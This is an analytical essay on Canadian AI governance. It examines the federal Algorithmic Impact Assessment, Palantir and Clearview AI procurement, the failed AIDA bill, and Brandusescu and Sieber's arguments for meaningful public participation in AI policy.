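| II | 26–50% | Software may | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | A person must | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system for screening benefit claims has a risk score of 54%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department scores well enough on mitigation, the risk score falls to about 46% and the system drops to Level II, where the software may reject a claim without anyone looking at it. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to rate its own precautions generously.

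Brandusescu objects that the AIA has no force outside federal departments, offers weak redress, relies on yes-or-no questions and uses one form for every sector. Brandusescu also argues that such tools leave the power structures of governments and companies unchanged.

Her objection about redress is strong. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, but the Directive does not create a new right of appeal or a right to compensation. She is only partly right that the questions have yes-or-no answers. Many do, but others offer a range of options or ask for a written explanation, which does not affect the score. A single form makes systems easier to compare but misses risks specific to fields such as medicine or policing.

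Suppliers on the Source List can publicly commit to asking their government clients for the results of the AIA. This commitment is not itself an assessment, it is not legally binding, and the government does not consider it when awarding contracts. In 2020, 45 of the 89 suppliers had made it. By October 2026, only 68 of the 246 entries were marked "yes" for the commitment, and Cohere's was marked "not yet".

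Palantir has made the commitment, but the contracts described above are all with National Defence. If the department treats the software as a national security system, there will be no assessment for Palantir to ask about.

### Free trials and Clearview AI

A department can also start using AI without buying anything. Brandusescu's example is Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police could identify people by their faces. Officers in several Canadian police forces used free trials of its software. In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioners found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law. The federal commissioner found that year that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which had also bought licences, had broken the law by using the software.

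Brandusescu and Yuan Stevens discuss the case in their essay *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement*. A free trial produces no contract for the public to find, and it avoids the screening that comes with a normal purchase. The Directive may not cover trials either, because it excludes systems in test environments. Yet police can harm someone with a wrong match during a trial just as easily as after a purchase.

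Trials can also shape later purchases. National Defence paid to test Gotham, but the test still led directly to a much larger contract awarded without competition. The department also evaluated Foundry, another Palantir product, on and off from 2022 to 2024.

### Brandusescu's remedies

In her 2025 paper, Brandusescu proposed a public register of all AI software trials in government that would name the companies involved. The House of Commons ethics committee made a similar recommendation in 2022, with an exception for national security. The register is her most practical proposal, because departments would need to publish little more than the product, the purpose and the dates. The main difficulty is enforcement, since an employee can sign up for a free tool without telling anyone. A trial that lasts a few weeks could also end before anyone adds it to the federal AI Register.

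She also wants a government list of companies directly linked to human rights abuses or complicit in them. The government would need to define what counts as a link, examine evidence from other countries and give companies a chance to reply. Otherwise a company could challenge its listing in court as unfair. Links could be hard to establish. For example, Brandusescu describes a partnership between Cohere and Palantir, but in June 2026 Cohere said it had no relationship with Palantir (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere says it is not working with Palantir*).

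Brandusescu wants the government to remove Palantir from the Source List. Trade agreements cover the list, so the government would have to base a removal on Palantir's conduct and apply the same standard to other companies. Removal would also change little in practice, because Palantir could keep its supply arrangements and National Defence could keep buying from it without competition. Limits on contracts awarded without competition, and on how far departments can expand them, would do more to address the problem she describes.

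Her broadest proposal is to make AIAs mandatory for every company operating in Canada. This would need legislation, because a Treasury Board directive binds only federal bodies, and the provinces could argue that parts of the law fell under their powers. The current questionnaire was designed for administrative decisions, so it also suits most companies poorly, and Brandusescu herself objects to using one form for every sector. A law could instead require assessments only for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, with different questions for each.

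She also asks Parliament to put the Directive into law and to require continued monitoring when a system's use or effects change. This would be easier than regulating every company, and it could give people a right they can enforce against a department. It would not apply to Palantir's military software unless Parliament also narrowed the national security exception.

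## Canada's failed AI bill and the public's say in AI policy

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not bind private companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have bound them, but not the federal departments that the directive covers. The government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, after two parts on consumer privacy. The bill died in January 2025.

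AIDA exempted federal institutions and any product or service under the defence minister's control, so it would not have covered Palantir's work for the special forces. Brandusescu wanted one law for the public and private sectors that would also hold suppliers like Palantir accountable.

### What AIDA would have done

Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

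- assess the risk of harm or biased results and take steps to reduce it
- monitor whether those steps worked
- keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to.

The minister of innovation, science and industry could have ordered an audit or told a company to stop using a dangerous system. Courts could have fined companies up to $10 million or 3% of their global revenue, whichever was higher, with larger fines for the worst offences.

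The bill left cabinet to define "high-impact" later, by regulation. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those for employment decisions, health care and policing.

The bill also defined harm narrowly. At a hearing in December 2023, a witness objected that it covered only harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to property (House of Commons, 2023). If software sent police to one neighbourhood too often, the whole community could suffer even if no resident could prove a personal loss.

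### Brandusescu and Sieber's four criticisms

Brandusescu gave evidence to the House of Commons industry committee on December 7, 2023, based on a brief she had written with Renée Sieber. The two made the same case at greater length in a 2025 article on the bill's failure. They wanted "shared prosperity", meaning that the benefits of innovation reach all parts of society instead of staying with the AI industry. In their view, AIDA treated regulation as a way to promote growth and assumed that everyone would gain. They found four problems, in this order:

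1. AIDA relied on public trust in the data economy and did nothing to ensure that people shared in the gains.
2. ISED, the federal industry department, would both promote and regulate AI.
3. The government did not consult the public enough.
4. The bill left out workers' rights, in Canada and abroad.

The first criticism relies on the preamble of Bill C-27, which treats people's trust in the digital economy as "key to ensuring its growth". But the preamble introduces the privacy reforms as well as AIDA, and AIDA's rules dealt with harm and bias. Taxes and labour law also spread wealth more directly than safety rules can. The criticism therefore fits how the government promoted the bill better than what the bill required.

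### ISED as promoter and regulator

The second criticism is stronger because ISED gives the largest AI contributions, and under AIDA its minister would also have enforced the law against companies the department funds. The minister would have chosen the AI and data commissioner from among senior public servants and decided which powers, if any, to delegate to them.

Brandusescu and Sieber compare ISED's dual role of promoting and regulating AI with that of a US agency that did both for nuclear energy. Congress split the agency in 1974, largely because of this conflict. Brandusescu told MPs that a department with both roles will "inevitably" favour commercial interests. That goes too far, because Canada's Competition Bureau is part of ISED and its commissioner still enforces competition law independently. An AI commissioner inside ISED could have worked similarly if the law had guaranteed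 the commissioner's powers.

Brandusescu wanted several departments, including those responsible for labour, to draft a new bill together. This would have brought in more expertise but could also have left no one clearly responsible for enforcement. An independent commissioner would have dealt with the conflict of interest more directly.

### Whom the government consulted

ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. It had held 30 round tables with 580 participants in 2018, four years earlier, but these were about its broader digital policy.

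The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, later pointed to about 300 meetings. According to the House of Commons transcript, the Conservative MP Rick Perkins said that the minister's own list showed 216 meetings with business, mostly large companies, and 28 with academics. Brandusescu and Sieber cite a count of nine with civil society. If there were 300 meetings in total, business had at least 72% of them, and its share would be larger if the total was lower. In a joint letter, BCCLA's *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee* (2023), civil society groups disputed the total and suggested that there had been far fewer meetings.

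Companies would have had to follow the law, so it made sense to consult them often. But the people a hiring or policing system might harm had almost no part in these meetings, which took place after the government had written the bill.

### What the bill offered workers

As an example of the harm to workers, Brandusescu cited Sama, an American company that hired people in Kenya to label and filter data for Meta and OpenAI. Some of these workers had to read or watch traumatic material. Another witness, the AI executive Alexandre Shee, told the committee that collecting, labelling and preparing data makes up 80% of the work in AI and that AIDA covered none of it.

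Brandusescu wrongly told MPs that Kenya's Supreme Court had ruled in favour of workers who sued Meta. The ruling came from a labour court, which had decided only that the workers could sue Meta in Kenya.

She and Sieber also write that neither the bill nor its amendments dealt with workers' rights. The amendments would have classified software for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high-impact, but would not have helped the people who label data or given employees a say in how employers monitor them.

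A federal AI law could not have done everything the authors wanted, because the provinces regulate most Canadian workplaces. Shee's more modest proposal was for companies to disclose how they collect and label their data, much as another Canadian law requires them to report on forced labour in their supply chains. This would let buyers avoid abusive suppliers but would not in itself improve workers' pay or conditions.

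### What they would put in its place

Brandusescu and Sieber's recommendations come under three headings: accountability, workers' rights and public participation.

They want outside auditors to test AI systems and a body separate from the regulator to monitor compliance. Companies would pay part of their profits into a trust that funds the audits. They would also post bonds to cover future harm, as mining companies do for site cleanup. The audits are the most practical part, since the auditors would not depend on a single client for their income. But a share of profits would raise nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss. The bonds would also be hard to price, because one AI model can have thousands of uses, while the damage from a mine is local and fairly predictable.

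For workers, they propose stronger rights to bring class actions, councils through which employees could influence the use of AI, and "data unions" that would bargain over people's data. They also want the public to take part at every stage of lawmaking.

### Why the bill died

Brandusescu and Sieber argue that these missed opportunities led to criticism and delay, and so to the bill's downfall. The immediate cause was the prorogation of Parliament on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. This ended Bill C-27 and 25 other bills, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

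Their explanation better accounts for why the bill was still unfinished after two and a half years. The Liberals had no majority, so they needed another party's support in committee. Civil society groups, the Assembly of First Nations and business all asked for more consultation, which suggests that the lack of it slowed the bill down. There is less evidence that leaving out workers' rights also slowed it.

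Vague drafting also contributed. Seventeen months after introducing the bill, the government was still explaining what "high-impact" meant, and MPs complained that large packages of amendments kept changing what they were supposed to study.

The decision to put AI and privacy in one bill also drew criticism. Perkins called AIDA a "bolt-on" to an earlier privacy bill that had failed. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked the committee to consider letting the privacy part go ahead while it consulted further on AIDA. Brandusescu likewise told the committee to remove AIDA and proceed with the rest of the bill. The Speaker had already ruled that MPs could vote on AIDA separately.

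The Chamber welcomed the government's promise to address its main concerns but wanted to see the amendments first, which shows that business did not simply oppose regulation. Some experts wanted the bill to pass. Ashley Casovan, who had led the first version of the Directive, was among about 75 researchers who signed a letter in April 2023 warning against further delay.

Better consultation might have produced a bill that passed sooner, but even a popular bill would have struggled to get through the House after late September 2024, when a dispute over documents from a federal green-technology fund began blocking most business there.

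### A new law or existing ones

Bianca Wylie, a specialist in public-interest technology who testified alongside Brandusescu, thought that Canada did not need an AI act. "We didn't regulate mathematics," she told MPs. She argued that AI can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, so each minister should start with the laws for their own sector, such as banking, health care or transport. New rules would follow only where those laws fell short.

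This has clear advantages, since a transport regulator already knows how cars fail and someone injured by a car already knows where to complain. Casovan replied that many systems would still fall between sectors. General-purpose chatbots are the obvious example, because one product can give medical advice, draft a contract and talk to a child.

Brandusescu took a position between the two. She wanted an AI law, but she did not want to centralise power in one department, and she thought the Privacy Commissioner could not do the job alone. Coordinating existing laws would meet part of her demand, but it would not give people the right she most wants them to have, to help decide whether an AI system should be used at all.

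### What counts as meaningful participation

Brandusescu and Sieber call participation meaningful when people can significantly influence a policy or product, including the power to help ban a system or take it out of service. People should be involved early, and they need neither technical expertise nor prior trust in AI. The authors suggest citizens' juries and assemblies, with pay for participants.

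Consultation is weaker, because an organiser can ask for opinions and then ignore them. Education teaches people about AI but gives them no power over it. Public trust is also different, since people can trust a system they don't control or help govern one they distrust.

In her 2021 report, Brandusescu gave an example of how the choice of venue can limit a public consultation. She writes that the federal privacy commissioner's consultation on AI and privacy in early 2020 consisted of two events in Montreal, both at the offices of StradigiAI, an AI company whose building policy required visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement might have discouraged attendees from sharing what they heard, and might have kept journalists or campaigners away.

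The example is weaker than she suggests. The commissioner also accepted written submissions, so people could take part without visiting the company. Her source for the meetings is a listing for an "AI Ethics" event, which leaves it unclear whether the commissioner's office organised them. Still, a public discussion of privacy law should not take place in a building where visitors have to promise secrecy.

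Brandusescu also complained more broadly that the public can comment on AI spending only after the government has decided on it. She interviewed Petra Molnar, a refugee law researcher at York University, who said that civil society and local communities were often absent when others set the agenda.

### AI for the Rest of Us

Brandusescu and Sieber's project AI for the Rest of Us studies what McGill University calls "meaningful participation in government decision-making processes being automated with AI". Brandusescu had already worked on the subject with Jess Reia in *Artificial Intelligence in the City* (2022), which brought together contributors from five continents to discuss technology in cities.

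Brandusescu, Sieber, Suthee Sangiambut and Abigail Adu-Daako have also published two large reviews of academic research on participation. For the first, *Who are the publics engaging in AI?* (2024), they used an algorithm to generate search terms, examined about 2,500 articles and studied around 100 documents closely. They found that researchers describe "the public" in many ways and often do not define it, and concluded that deciding who counts as the public is an exercise of power. For example, a city that defines the public as the users of a service leaves out people who were refused it.

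For the second review, Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2025), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, started with more than 3,000 articles from fields including urban studies, public policy and computer science. They narrowed these down with manual and automated steps and sorted the research into five themes:

- participation as a by-product of automating government
- participation through AI tools
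- participation as quantification
- participation as a way for experts to build trust
- participation as meaningful.

With few exceptions, the researchers they reviewed did not challenge the authority of experts. They focused on how people took part and paid little attention to whether participating gave people any influence.

These reviews are good evidence of a gap in the research, but they do not show how often governments ignore the public, or whether giving people more power leads to better AI systems. The sorting also depends on the authors' judgement of what counts as meaningful.

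Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites the second review to argue that research on participation often avoids the question of political power. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data for public AI projects, also cites the review's call for public control, but treats donating data as a form of that control. People who donate data may have no say in what happens to it, so this version leaves out the main point of the idea.

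### Objections to public participation

One objection is that public participation is too slow for a technology that changes quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the government introduced AIDA, and the government then had to propose new rules for general-purpose systems. Brandusescu told MPs that participation would "drive innovation, not slow it down", but she offered no evidence for this, and her article with Sieber accepts that broad participation implies delays. The better reply is that AIDA skipped public consultation at the start and still failed after 31 months. The public can also debate lasting questions, such as whether police should use facial recognition, without keeping up with each new model.

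Another objection is that the people who turn up are not typical, since they tend to have more free time and stronger opinions than most. Choosing people by lot and paying them helps, and Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly that works this way. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, the assembly's members draft policy with elected politicians, and the results last longer. The centre is not neutral, because it promotes this kind of assembly. A random sample of 100 people may include no refugees, or nobody whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud. An organiser would have to invite such people deliberately, and Brandusescu and Sieber warn in their research that whoever chooses them has power over the result.

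Governments can also use participation to make a decision they have already made look democratic, which critics call "participation washing". *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health and the Public's Role* cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that involving more citizens is not enough unless they contribute to real decisions. Brandusescu and Sieber agree, but do not explain what should happen when an assembly and an elected parliament disagree. A workable rule would require the government to consult the public before deciding, keep open the option of rejecting the system, and explain publicly why it departed from any recommendation. This would leave the final decision to Parliament but make the public harder to ignore.

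### AI for All

The government consulted far more widely on its next AI strategy, inviting public comments for a month in October 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known as AI for All, reports more than 11,000 submissions and advice from a task force of 28 experts. Brandusescu and Sieber criticised this task force as too focused on industry.

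This was an improvement on AIDA because anyone could respond and the government had not yet published its plan. The public's influence on the strategy is much less clear. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, writes in his introduction that the strategy reflects the voices of those who took part, but he does not name a decision they changed. The strategy reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful. It also aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The public may have influenced how Canada adopts AI, but the government seems to have decided for itself that adoption should speed up.

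Critics organised a separate People's Consultation on AI. In an invitation reproduced by the Living Library, they asked "whether–and how–AI should be adopted and governed in Canada". Asking whether AI should be adopted brings the consultation closer to Brandusescu and Sieber's idea of participation, but the organisers cannot make the government act on the answers.

AI for All uses some of the same language as Brandusescu and Sieber. It promises "shared prosperity" and an economy for "the many, not the few", and it states that Canadians should actively shape how AI is used in their lives. However, the measures that follow this principle are mainly training, job placements and access to AI tools. The closest it comes to public control is its support for Indigenous self-determination over AI in Indigenous contexts. It promises workers technology that helps them do their jobs, but no new legal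 rights over how employers use it.

It also calls trust its "north star" and argues that people need to trust AI before they will use it. This is close to what Brandusescu and Sieber criticised in AIDA, although the strategy also promises laws that could earn that trust:

- a consumer privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy and more protection for children's data
- online safety laws, with legal tools against deepfakes and rules to make chatbots safer
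- a continued review of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal information.

None of these is a general AI law like AIDA. The strategy also promises protection from biased algorithms, but its list of planned measures does not name a law that would provide it. A new certification programme is meant to help buyers identify trustworthy products, but it does not require every company with a high-risk system to test that system. The strategy is closer to Wylie's preference for working through existing areas of law than to the broad act that Brandusescu wanted.

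On June 1, 2026, the House of Commons industry committee, which had studied AIDA, heard evidence on the risks and regulation of AI in strategic industries (House of Commons, 2026). In 2023, Brandusescu had told the same committee that televised hearings were not enough and asked MPs to hold town halls and go to the people who would have to live with the results.
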